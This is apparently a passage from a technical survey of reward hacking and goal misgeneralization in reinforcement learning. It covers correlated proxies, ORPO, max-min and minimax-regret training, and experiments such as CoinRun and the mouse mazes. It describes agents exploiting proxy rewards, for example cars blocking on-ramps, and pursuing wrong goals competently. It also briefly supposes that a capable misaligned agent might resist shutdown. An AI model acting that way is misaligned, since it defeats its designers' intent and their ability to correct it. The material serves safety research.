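Designers usually choose a proxy reward because it tracks what they want in the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this idea to define reward hacking. Multiplying a policy's occupancy measure by $1-\gamma$ gives a probability distribution over state-action pairs. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the intended reward is $r>0$ on pairs drawn from the reference policy's distribution. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a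 proxy has a lower value under the intended reward than the reference policy does.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the intended reward. Comparing the result with the reference policy sets a threshold for failure, so a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking. Unlike unhackability, the definition allows a proxy to be badly wrong about behaviour that the reference policy rarely or never produces.

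On the courier data above, the proxy's correlation with the intended reward is 0.51. If the reference policy scanned at the depot only 0.1% of the time and took the road slightly more often, the correlation would be 0.92. In both cases, a courier that optimises the proxy alone always scans at the depot and earns an intended reward of 0, far below the reference policy. A high correlation therefore doesn't make a proxy safe to optimise without limit.

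Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in four realistic tasks and a gridworld. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the intended reward was based on commuting time. The two were correlated under ordinary driving, but the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. If $L$ is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the reference policy's for each state-action pair, this divergence is the average of $(L-1)^2$ over the reference policy's distribution. They call the method ORPO, for Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization. It differs from the usual language-model penalty in two ways:

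- It compares how often the policies visit each state as well as what they do there. Small changes in action can accumulate. For example, giving a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time can move the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.
- It penalises large ratios much more heavily. The Kullback–Leibler penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio, and the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself.

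In the glucose task, the proxy was the cost of treatment and the intended reward was the patient's health. The reference policy scored −72.6 thousand on health, and a policy trained on the proxy alone scored −599 thousand. Adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, while a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand of a policy trained on the intended reward. For a language model, each prompt is a one-step problem, so penalizing occupancy instead of actions makes no difference. There the two divergences gave similar scores, 16.81 and 16.94, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy. The scores for penalized policies are for the best penalty strength in each case, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they could measure the intended reward.

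### The worst reward that fits the correlation

ORPO optimises one proxy and adds a penalty. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead apply the worst-case definition. Their uncertainty set contains every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy on the reference policy's data, and they look for the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set.

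To fix the scale, they give every reward in the set the same mean and the same spread on the reference data. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Let $Z$ be the proxy after the same adjustment, and let $m$ be the average of $Z$ under the new policy. The worst case then follows in five steps:

1. Every reward in the set has the form $R=rZ+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,U$, where $U$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $Z$ on the reference data. The adversary can choose only $U$.
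2. The new policy's average reward is therefore $rm$ plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times its average of $U$.
3. The new policy's average of $U$ equals the average of $L\,U$ over the reference data, where $L$ is the frequency ratio.
4. Because $U$ has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with $Z$, only the remainder $L-1-mZ$ affects that average. The mean square of this remainder is $\chi^2-m^2$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence.
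5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $L\,U$ is at least $-\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$. The adversary reaches this minimum by making $U$ proportional to the negative of the remainder.

The max-min objective is therefore

$$\max_\pi\;\Big[\,r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}\,\Big].$$

Liu and colleagues derive it with Lagrange multipliers and use a similar geometric argument to confirm that the adversary's choice is the true minimum. The reference policy always scores 0, so if the set contains the intended reward, the bracket is a lower bound on the policy's improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the intended reward on the reference data.

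Suppose $r=0.8$ and $m=0.5$, so the new policy's average proxy reward is half a standard deviation above the reference policy's. If the divergence is 1, the bound is $0.4-0.6\sqrt{0.75}$, or about −0.12, so the policy may be worse than the reference. If the divergence is 0.3, the bound is $0.4-0.6\sqrt{0.05}$, or about +0.27. The bound is positive whenever the divergence is below about 0.69.

Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved the bound $\frac1r\big(m-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}\big)$, which gives about −0.13 and +0.21 in these two cases. The newer max-min bound is the exact minimum over the set, so no valid bound can be higher. Both bounds are positive under the same condition, $m>\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so the max-min bound guarantees improvement for the same policies, but by a larger amount.

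With the first reference policy and the true correlation of 0.51, the courier's max-min policy takes the bridge 97.8% of the time and scans at the depot 2.2%. It guarantees an improvement of 0.47 in the original units, which raises the intended value from 8.82 to 9.29. The policy still scans sometimes because the set contains a reward under which scanning at the depot is very valuable. The max-min policy does well because the reference policy sometimes scanned at the depot and the designers were given the right correlation.

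### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in the five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. They trained every policy on the proxy alone. In the tomato gridworld, the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In the language-model task, a small reward model is the proxy and a much larger one stands in for the intended reward. Higher numbers are better throughout, and each environment has its own scale for the intended value:

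| Environment | Intended value, reference | Intended value, ORPO | Intended value, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic control | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

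The max-min policy had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, but ORPO had the higher intended value in three. Both can be true because the intended reward need not be the worst one in the set. Part of the improvement in the worst case came from estimating the frequency ratio more accurately. In the larger environments, both methods estimate this ratio with a separate neural network, and Liu and colleagues trained the max-min method's network for longer. When they gave ORPO the same extra training, its worst case improved from −27.5 to −8.8 in the glucose task and from −1.51 to −1.09 in the tomato grid, where it beat the max-min policy.

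All the worst cases in the table are below zero, which is what the reference policy would score on the same measure. An exact solution to the max-min problem could not score below zero, because it could always copy the reference policy. So either training did not find the max-min policy in any of the five environments, or the worst-case estimates are poor. In both cases, none of these policies is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy, although all five max-min policies did improve on it.

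The results also depend heavily on $r$, which designers normally don't know. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of $r$, from 0.1 to 0.9, in every environment except the language model. In 23 of these 36 cases, the max-min policy's intended value was below the reference policy's, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate $r$ when the true one is unknown, because 0.3 to 0.4 worked well for traffic and tomatoes. But in the pandemic and glucose tasks, those settings gave policies worse than the reference, and only settings of 0.7 or more gave better ones.

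### What the set leaves out

The correlation restricts rewards only where the reference policy goes. If the reference policy never takes some action in some state, the reward there can be arbitrarily low without affecting the correlation, so any policy that tries the action there has an unlimited worst-case loss. Both bounds therefore cover only policies that take only actions the reference policy sometimes takes in the same state, and they give no guarantee for a new and better way of doing the task. The worst cases in the table also leave out any unvisited state-action pairs that Liu and colleagues detected. This omission favours ORPO in the tomato grid, where it spent about 25 times as much of its time on such pairs as the max-min policy did.

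Even within the reference policy's range, the test can reject real improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any $r$ between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy is better than the reference policy under both rewards, but no policy has a bound above zero.

Liu and colleagues propose estimating $r$, with a confidence interval, from examples labelled with the intended reward. But a sample can easily miss rare mistakes. A sample of 100 decisions by the courier's reference policy contains no depot scan 37% of the time. The proxy and the intended reward agree on everything else, so the estimated correlation in such a sample is exactly 1. At $r=1$ the penalty disappears, and the max-min policy always scans at the depot.

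Widening the set has the opposite problem. Suppose the courier's designers add the possibility that the customer doesn't want the parcel, so a delivery is worth −10. In the worst case, the bridge is then worth −9.5 and the road −12, while scanning at the depot is worth 0 because nothing is delivered. The maximin courier therefore never makes a delivery. In general, if a set contains both $R$ and $-R$, no policy can have a worst-case value above zero, and a policy that achieves nothing may be as good as any.

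### How to choose a better set

One response is to exclude rewards that make no sense for the task. Liu and colleagues do this in a second version of their method, which considers only nonnegative weighted sums of known features. Over this smaller set, the worst-case values were above the reference policy's by 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. Values under the intended reward were also better than the general max-min policy's, at −675 and −9.9. But the proxies lacked a feature from the intended reward, commuting time in the traffic task and political cost in the pandemic task. When Liu and colleagues included these features in the test, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so restricting the set to known features helps only if the designers haven't forgotten one that matters.

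Correlated proxies are another way to address the problem of inaction, because the safe choice becomes copying the reference policy instead of doing nothing. This works well if the reference policy is already useful. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if it is nearly optimal, any policy with a positive bound is nearly optimal too. A poor reference policy gives much less protection, since a policy can outperform it and still have large regret.

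Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and coauthors introduced in 2017, builds the set from the way the proxy came about. Liu and colleagues describe it as inferring the intended objective from the proxy and its training context. The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If $\pi_{R'}$ is the policy that the proxy $R'$ produces there, the probability that designers who want $R$ would write $R'$ is

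$$\Pr(R'\mid R)\propto e^{\,k\,V^{\pi_{R'}}_{R}},$$

where $k$ measures how reliably they choose well. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward, and a cautious agent can guard against all the plausible ones.

Suppose the courier's scanner originally worked only at the customer's door. The proxy and the intended reward would then have led to the same behaviour, so the choice of proxy gives no evidence about which reward the designers meant. If the scanner later starts to work at the depot, the agent still considers both rewards possible, so it has the same two-reward set as at the start of this discussion and takes the bridge.

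The method helps less if the designers made their mistake in an environment they knew. If the scanner already worked at the depot when they wrote the proxy, the method treats their choice as evidence that they wanted depot scans. With $k=1$ and only these two rewards as candidates, the choice of proxy favours the wrong reward by about 8,300 to 1. Inverse reward design therefore suits errors that appear only in new conditions. It also needs the intended reward to be among its initial candidates.

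For language models, the set of possible rewards can come from uncertainty about whose preferences the training data represent. Sahu and Wells consider all distributions of preference data within a set distance of the observed one, and train the model to do as well as possible on the worst one. In their experiments, this method worked better than earlier ones on mixtures of preferences that were absent from training. It addresses the complaint that one reward model cannot represent everyone, but only for populations close enough to the one that supplied the data.

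A simpler approach is to train several reward models and combine them. In Liu and colleagues' language-model task, averaging five models that differed only in their random starting point raised the intended value from 15.97 to 16.12, while the max-min method reached 16.32 and ORPO reached 16.51. All five models had learned from the same preference data, so they could easily share mistakes.

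## What if a policy stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. Suppose the courier's designers repair its reward so that only parcels that reach their customers earn any, then train it in simulated towns where the customer always lives in the last house on the street. The courier may learn to find the customer or to go to the last house, and both policies earn full reward in training. In a town where the customer lives halfway along the street, a courier that learned to go to the last house will still steer around the traffic, but it will pass the customer and leave the parcel at the wrong door.

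### Two dimensions of robustness

Another courier might fail in the new town by getting stuck in a hedge. Neither courier delivers anything, so their rewards drop by the same amount, and the drop doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) therefore proposes treating robustness as two quantities, capability and alignment. The courier in the hedge has lost its capability, while the one at the last house is still capable but pursues the wrong objective.

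More robustness isn't always better. If a courier has learned to go to the last house, making it better at coping with unfamiliar streets leads it to misdeliver more parcels. Mikulik considers this kind of failure generally more dangerous than a loss of capability, because a sufficiently capable agent with the wrong objective might resist being shut down.

Mikulik acknowledges that the two dimensions have no obvious measure, unlike the drop in reward. In a comment on Mikulik's post, the user William_S suggests measuring capability by inferring a reward function from the agent's behaviour in the new situation, training a fresh system until it does equally well on that reward, and counting the training steps. The courier in the hedge would get a low score, because standing still is easy to learn. But the count depends on the training algorithm, and as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour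 alone doesn't determine the reward.

Another approach defines both dimensions through optimisation. Let $L(t)$ be the value of the designers' objective after $t$ steps of optimisation, and $G(t)$ the value of the objective that the system actually optimises. The system's capability is its average improvement in $G$ over the long run, and its alignment is the ratio

$$\text{alignment}=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[L(t)-L(0)\big]}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[G(t)-G(0)\big]}.$$

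The designers' progress then equals capability times alignment. Each is robust if it stays approximately the same when someone perturbs the optimiser, for example by changing its data.

Under the earlier proxy that rewarded "delivered" scans, for example, a courier that starts by choosing at random and ends up always scanning at the depot gains 0.83 in proxy value and loses 5.83 in intended value, so its alignment is −7. If every proxy reward were ten times as large, the courier would behave identically but its alignment would be −0.7. Only the sign is meaningful unless someone fixes the scale. The definition also describes the limit of endless training, sets no tolerance for "approximately", and requires knowing what the system actually optimises, which is usually the hard part.

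### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this failure in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, one of the video games they used, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

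The training levels were randomly generated, but the coin's position never varied. *CoinRun* (2023), which followed the same procedure, used 100,000 such levels and 200 million training steps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often.

To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers made the wall at the end permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, so its goal was apparently to move right rather than to reach the wall. The critic, the part of the system that estimates value during training, had instead learned to give its highest estimates just in front of the wall. In a test on 950 images, the presence of a coin did not significantly change its estimates.

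Two further tests show how varied such proxies can be. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines whether we can predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They then tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough that, after giving every object a score for each agent, Brown and Young could predict the more frequent choice in 89.7%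 of the pairs they had held back.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues saw the opposite in their maze, so the preferred feature seems to depend on details of the set-up. Agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. The latest reward is therefore not enough to predict what an agent will pursue.

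### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. Under one, the trajectory comes from an agent that pursues some reward $R$. Under the other, it comes from a "device" $d$, a policy that follows fixed rules without pursuing anything. With prior probabilities $\eta$ over rewards and devices, the two explanations give the trajectory the probabilities

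$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories.

One test of the definition used a small grid where each possible reward was for reaching one particular square. The test assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that went to the goal's old position was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that got lost. But a policy that found the goal wherever it was also scored 0.9999. This probability therefore separates competent behaviour from breakdown, but only the low-reward condition separates the wrong goal from the right one.

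Langosco and colleagues never define "low", so it is unclear whether an average of 5 out of 10 would count for an agent that always runs right and sometimes hits a coin by accident. A limit on regret works better here than the threshold that Marklund and colleagues use for harm, although someone still has to choose the limit. Their threshold is the value that people would get with no agent. In CoinRun that value is zero and no agent can earn less, so no agent would ever count as misgeneralizing.

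Langosco and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their definition. A useful prior over goals is hard to choose, and the sums quickly become impossible to compute as environments grow.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that also applies outside reinforcement learning and adds a condition. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already achieves that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, a model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one.

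If the customer lives on an island that the courier cannot reach, for example, leaving the parcel at the last house is a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition. Langosco and colleagues' definition could still count it as goal misgeneralization. But the terms "a little tuning" and "well" in Shah and colleagues' definition also need thresholds, and they call their account of capability provisional.

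One of their examples supports Mikulik's view that competent failures can be worse. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and received large negative rewards, even though it could observe them. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

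In another example, the agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, which left them with fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this. The short episodes contained evidence about the right goal, since only apples earned a reward, but a policy that overvalued shields could still do well in them.

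### Levels that distinguish two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how often training must include situations that separate the true goal, which is the intended reward, from a proxy goal that the agent might learn instead. The paper calls each situation, such as one of the courier's towns, a level. A level fixes the starting conditions and the dynamics, and the policy can observe which level it is in.

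A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the true goal, which is Brown and colleagues' condition for an aligned reward. Training in such a level can never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy optimally. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret greater than $C$ under the true goal. For example, a town is non-distinguishing if the customer lives in the last house and distinguishing otherwise.

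In a proxy-distinguishing shift, a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is $\alpha$ near 0 and $\beta$ near 1.

### Average value and largest regret

Ordinary training is meant to maximise average value over the training levels, but it rarely finds the exact maximum. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and training may return any policy whose average is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha\le\epsilon$, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true value there.

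To see why, take a policy that pursues the proxy in every level and does badly on the true goal wherever the proxy allows it. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels.

If a courier always goes to the last house, and the customer lives elsewhere in 1% of training towns and 90% of real towns, the courier's average regret is 0.01 in training and 0.9 in real towns. The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, but not how likely this is.

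The alternative is to look for a minimax-regret policy, whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\epsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\epsilon$ of the best true value under any distribution over the same set of levels. The proof takes three steps:

1. Because a policy can observe the level, one policy can combine the best behaviour for each level. Its regret is zero everywhere, so the smallest possible largest regret is zero.
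2. A policy within $\epsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\epsilon$ in every level.
3. An average of numbers that are all at most $\epsilon$ is also at most $\epsilon$, however often each level occurs in deployment.

The courier that always goes to the last house has a regret of 1 in some towns, so it fails by a wide margin even if those towns are extremely rare in training. The proof doesn't involve the proxy, so designers don't need to know in advance which wrong goals the agent could learn. Conversely, a policy that stays within $\epsilon$ of the best under every distribution over the levels must be within $\epsilon$ of minimax regret.

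With perfect training, maximizing average return and minimizing the largest regret would agree on every level that could appear, because a policy can reach the highest average only by doing its best in each one. When training falls slightly short, a policy can still have a nearly optimal average while losing a lot in a rare level, which a limit on the largest regret would prevent. The theorem therefore follows almost immediately once a nearly minimax-regret policy exists, and the difficulty is finding one.

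If the policy can't observe the level, the guarantee weakens. Suppose the customer lives in the first house in one town and the last house in another, and the courier can't tell which town it is in and has time to try only one house. Tossing a coin gives a regret of 0.5 in both towns, and no policy has a lower maximum. Minimax regret therefore doesn't require the courier to reduce its regret below 0.5 in a third town where the customer's house is clearly marked, although it could reach zero there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add this gap to the bound. They note that a refinement of minimax regret by Michael Beukman and coauthors can address it.

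### The mouse experiments

In practice, designers can approximate minimax regret by training against an adversary, a program that looks for levels in which the current policy has high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with ordinary training in three maze games, each with a mouse as the agent:

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
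| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The classification is approximate, because walls cut off the cheese in some mazes, and some arrangements of keys and chests don't penalise the proxy. In the dish game, the researchers repeated the dish's position six times in the agent's input to make the agent more likely to pursue the proxy. They varied the share of training levels that were distinguishing from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the policies only on distinguishing levels.

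Ordinary training used domain randomization, which draws fresh levels from the fixed training distribution. The researchers also tested two adversaries. Robust prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could make variants of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

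Calculating regret for either adversary requires the best achievable value in each level. One version used the highest return any earlier policy had earned in that level. The other computed the true maximum with a search algorithm, which is possible in small mazes but not in most real tasks.

Policies trained with domain randomization misgeneralized in the corner and key games until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is not a general rule. The misgeneralizing policies still did well on non-distinguishing levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than lost their capabilities.

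The adversaries usually helped. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer. ACCEL with the exact maximum did well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, even one in 100,000. Mazes with unreachable cheese didn't cause problems for the adversaries, since no policy has any regret in them, and they quickly disappeared from the store.

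There were also clear failures:

- Every method had a share of distinguishing levels below which it misgeneralized, except ACCEL with the exact maximum, which failed only when there were none at all. An adversary can't select or copy a kind of level that it has never seen.
- In the key game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. When chests are scarce, the agent rarely earns a high return by chance, so the estimated maximum is too low and the adversary overlooks the levels that matter.
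- Some policies had blind spots. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, even some generally successful policies failed at certain positions.

When ACCEL's edits could freely move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it prevented misgeneralization even when the original distribution had no distinguishing levels. The adversary's ability to create such levels therefore matters as much as the objective. The strongest results also relied on knowing the true maximum return, so designers may need better regret estimates to match them in practice.

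### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem covers only shifts within the set of levels used for training. If none of the simulated towns has a customer halfway along the street, a courier can have zero regret in all of them and still always go to the last house. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train on distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, for example in a simulator. Where this is impossible, the agent needs another way to resolve the ambiguity. Tu Trinh and coauthors have studied agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent in *CoinRun* kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward there, and generalized correctly to the coin.

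The reward must also be right in every level, including the rare ones, which may be the harder condition to meet. Suppose a courier's reward is correct in almost every town, but in a few the scanner works at the depot and the reward counts scans made there. An adversary that measures regret by this reward would find those towns, because a courier pursuing the intended goal would appear to do badly in them. Training would then teach the courier to scan at the depot. Under domain randomization, by contrast, the courier might rarely see such a town. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in such corner cases, and suggest treating the true goal as uncertain there.

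### Why a simpler policy can win

The theorem about average value leaves open why training would choose the proxy when the true goal earns slightly more. Langosco and colleagues suggested that proxies are often easier to learn. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, make this idea precise for an idealised learner, which spreads probability over all possible settings of a neural network and updates it after each trajectory. After $n$ trajectories, the learner favours the group of similar policies with the lowest value of

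$$n\,G+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $G$ is their regret and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. It is low if many nearby settings of the network have almost the same regret, and high if only a few do.

Regret is multiplied by $n$ and complexity only by its logarithm, so regret decides in the end. Until then, a simpler policy can beat one with lower regret. If $\Delta G$ is its extra regret and $\Delta\lambda$ its advantage in complexity, the learner prefers it as long as

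$$\frac{n}{\ln n}<\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta G}.$$

Elliott and colleagues tested whether ordinary training shows the same pattern, using a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In one set of 25 runs, the cheese was in a random position in 60% of episodes and in the corner in the rest. The agent typically went through three stages:

| Stage | Behaviour | Average estimated complexity |
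|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret stayed nearly constant within each stage, then fell sharply between stages as complexity jumped. Stopping training during the second stage would have produced a capable agent that pursued the corner. With some other settings, the agent skipped the second stage.

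Together with the earlier theorem, this suggests why rare distinguishing levels are such a problem. A proxy policy loses value only in those levels, so its extra regret shrinks in proportion to their share. For illustration, the complexities of the last two stages give a $\Delta\lambda$ of about 203. Suppose the proxy policy loses a value of 1 in each distinguishing level. If those are 1% of levels, $\Delta G$ is 0.01 and the idealised learner prefers the proxy policy until about 250,000 trajectories. If they are 0.1%, it prefers the proxy policy until about 3 million.

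These figures can't predict real training runs, because the exact relationship between the idealised learner and ordinary gradient-based training is still unknown. The main theorem also requires that no trajectory's return exceeds the best expected return from its starting point, which holds in a deterministic maze but usually fails when outcomes are partly random. The experiments support the qualitative prediction that regret falls in steps as complexity rises, but only in one small environment.

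## What should a policy's performance be compared with?

Minimax regret compares a courier's earnings with the most it could have earned, while maximin uses only its guaranteed earnings. The two criteria can therefore lead to different policies even when the designers agree on the intended reward and the uncertainty set.

### Worst-case value against largest regret

Suppose again that the courier's designers know only that $q$ lies between 0.6 and 0.95. Under the intended reward, its options compare as follows:

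| Policy | Value, $q=0.95$ | Value, $q=0.6$ | Regret, $q=0.95$ | Regret, $q=0.6$ | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 9.5 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Road | 8 | 8 | 1.5 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Scan at depot | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 8 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Bridge 3/7, road 4/7 | 8.64 | 7.14 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 7.14 | 0.86 |

The maximin courier takes the road, because no other policy guarantees 8. The minimax-regret courier randomises, taking the bridge with probability $b$ and the road otherwise. Its regret is $1.5(1-b)$ at $q=0.95$ and $2b$ at $q=0.6$. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $b=3/7$, where both are 6/7. Regret is lower for every $q$ between 0.6 and 0.95.

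This regret is an average over the courier's random choice. On any one trip, the courier can lose 2 by wrongly taking the bridge or 1.5 by wrongly taking the road. If the designers don't allow randomising, the road has the lower maximum regret, so it is the best choice under both criteria.

Maximin and minimax regret disagree here only because the best achievable value varies with $q$, from 8 to 9.5. If it were the same for every $q$ in the set, regret would be a constant minus value, so every maximin policy would also be a minimax-regret policy.

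Critics of maximin usually say it is too cautious. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which deals with uncertain rewards, favours minimax regret because that criterion penalises a policy under a given reward only if another policy would do better under that reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who trace minimax regret to Leonard Savage's 1951 work, point out that maximin can also permit goal misgeneralization if the best achievable return is low in some situations.

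In the courier example, suppose the set also includes a flood in which nobody can reach the customer, so every choice is worth 0. Every policy in the table then has a worst-case value of 0, so maximin no longer favors the road over scanning at the depot. The flood does not affect minimax regret, because every policy has zero regret in it.

Another weakness of minimax regret is that it can depend on options the agent never takes. Suppose that $q$ is 0.95 in calm weather and 0.6 in a storm, and that the courier can also use a ferry, which always delivers in calm weather and never in a storm. The ferry raises the best achievable value in calm weather to 10, so the regret there becomes 0.5 for the bridge and 2 for the road. The minimax-regret courier still never takes the ferry, but its probability of taking the bridge rises from 3/7 to 4/7.

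A defender of the criterion can reply that the ferry should count because, when it is available, taking the road in calm weather forgoes more value. That seems fair when the ferry is a real option. It is less convincing when the best possible value comes from a policy that no available training method could find, because the designers then give up guaranteed value to stay close to a level of performance they can't reach.

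Minimax regret can also be hard to compute. In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Kim (2012) describes the problem as intractable for uncertain rewards and looks for an efficient algorithm anyway. The difficulty doesn't arise with a short list of rewards, because designers can work out the best value under each reward in advance and take the difference between it and the policy's value. It arises with continuous sets, where the adversary picks a reward and a competing policy together.

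*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives a Bellman equation for regret when dynamics and costs are uncertain and the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest cost. Its algorithm finds an exact minimax-regret policy if the uncertainties are independent, much as rectangularity makes maximin tractable. If the uncertainties are linked, the algorithm plans over longer stretches of behaviour, which improves the solution but takes more computation.

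Regret can also cover uncertainty about both the world and the objective. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses a finite uncertainty set of decision processes that share their states, actions and discount factor but may differ in their dynamics, rewards and starting distributions. A policy's score is its largest regret over the set.

### Other values to compare with

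The best achievable value is only one possible point of comparison. Suppose that without a robot, a clerk would carry the parcels on foot and get half of them to the customer, which is worth 5. The reference policy from the earlier example takes the bridge 60% of the time and the road 39%, and scans at the depot 1%. At $q=0.95$, the courier's choices then differ from each comparison value by these amounts:

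| Compared with | Comparison value | Bridge | Road | Scan at depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable value | 9.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −9.5 |
| Reference policy | 8.82 | +0.68 | −0.82 | −8.82 |
| Choosing at random | 5.83 | +3.67 | +2.17 | −5.83 |
| No robot | 5 | +4.5 | +3 | −5 |
| Worst achievable value | 0 | +9.5 | +8 | 0 |

Each row subtracts a single number from all three choices, so their order is the same in every row. But whether a choice counts as an improvement depends on the comparison. The road is worse than the reference policy but clearly better than having no robot.

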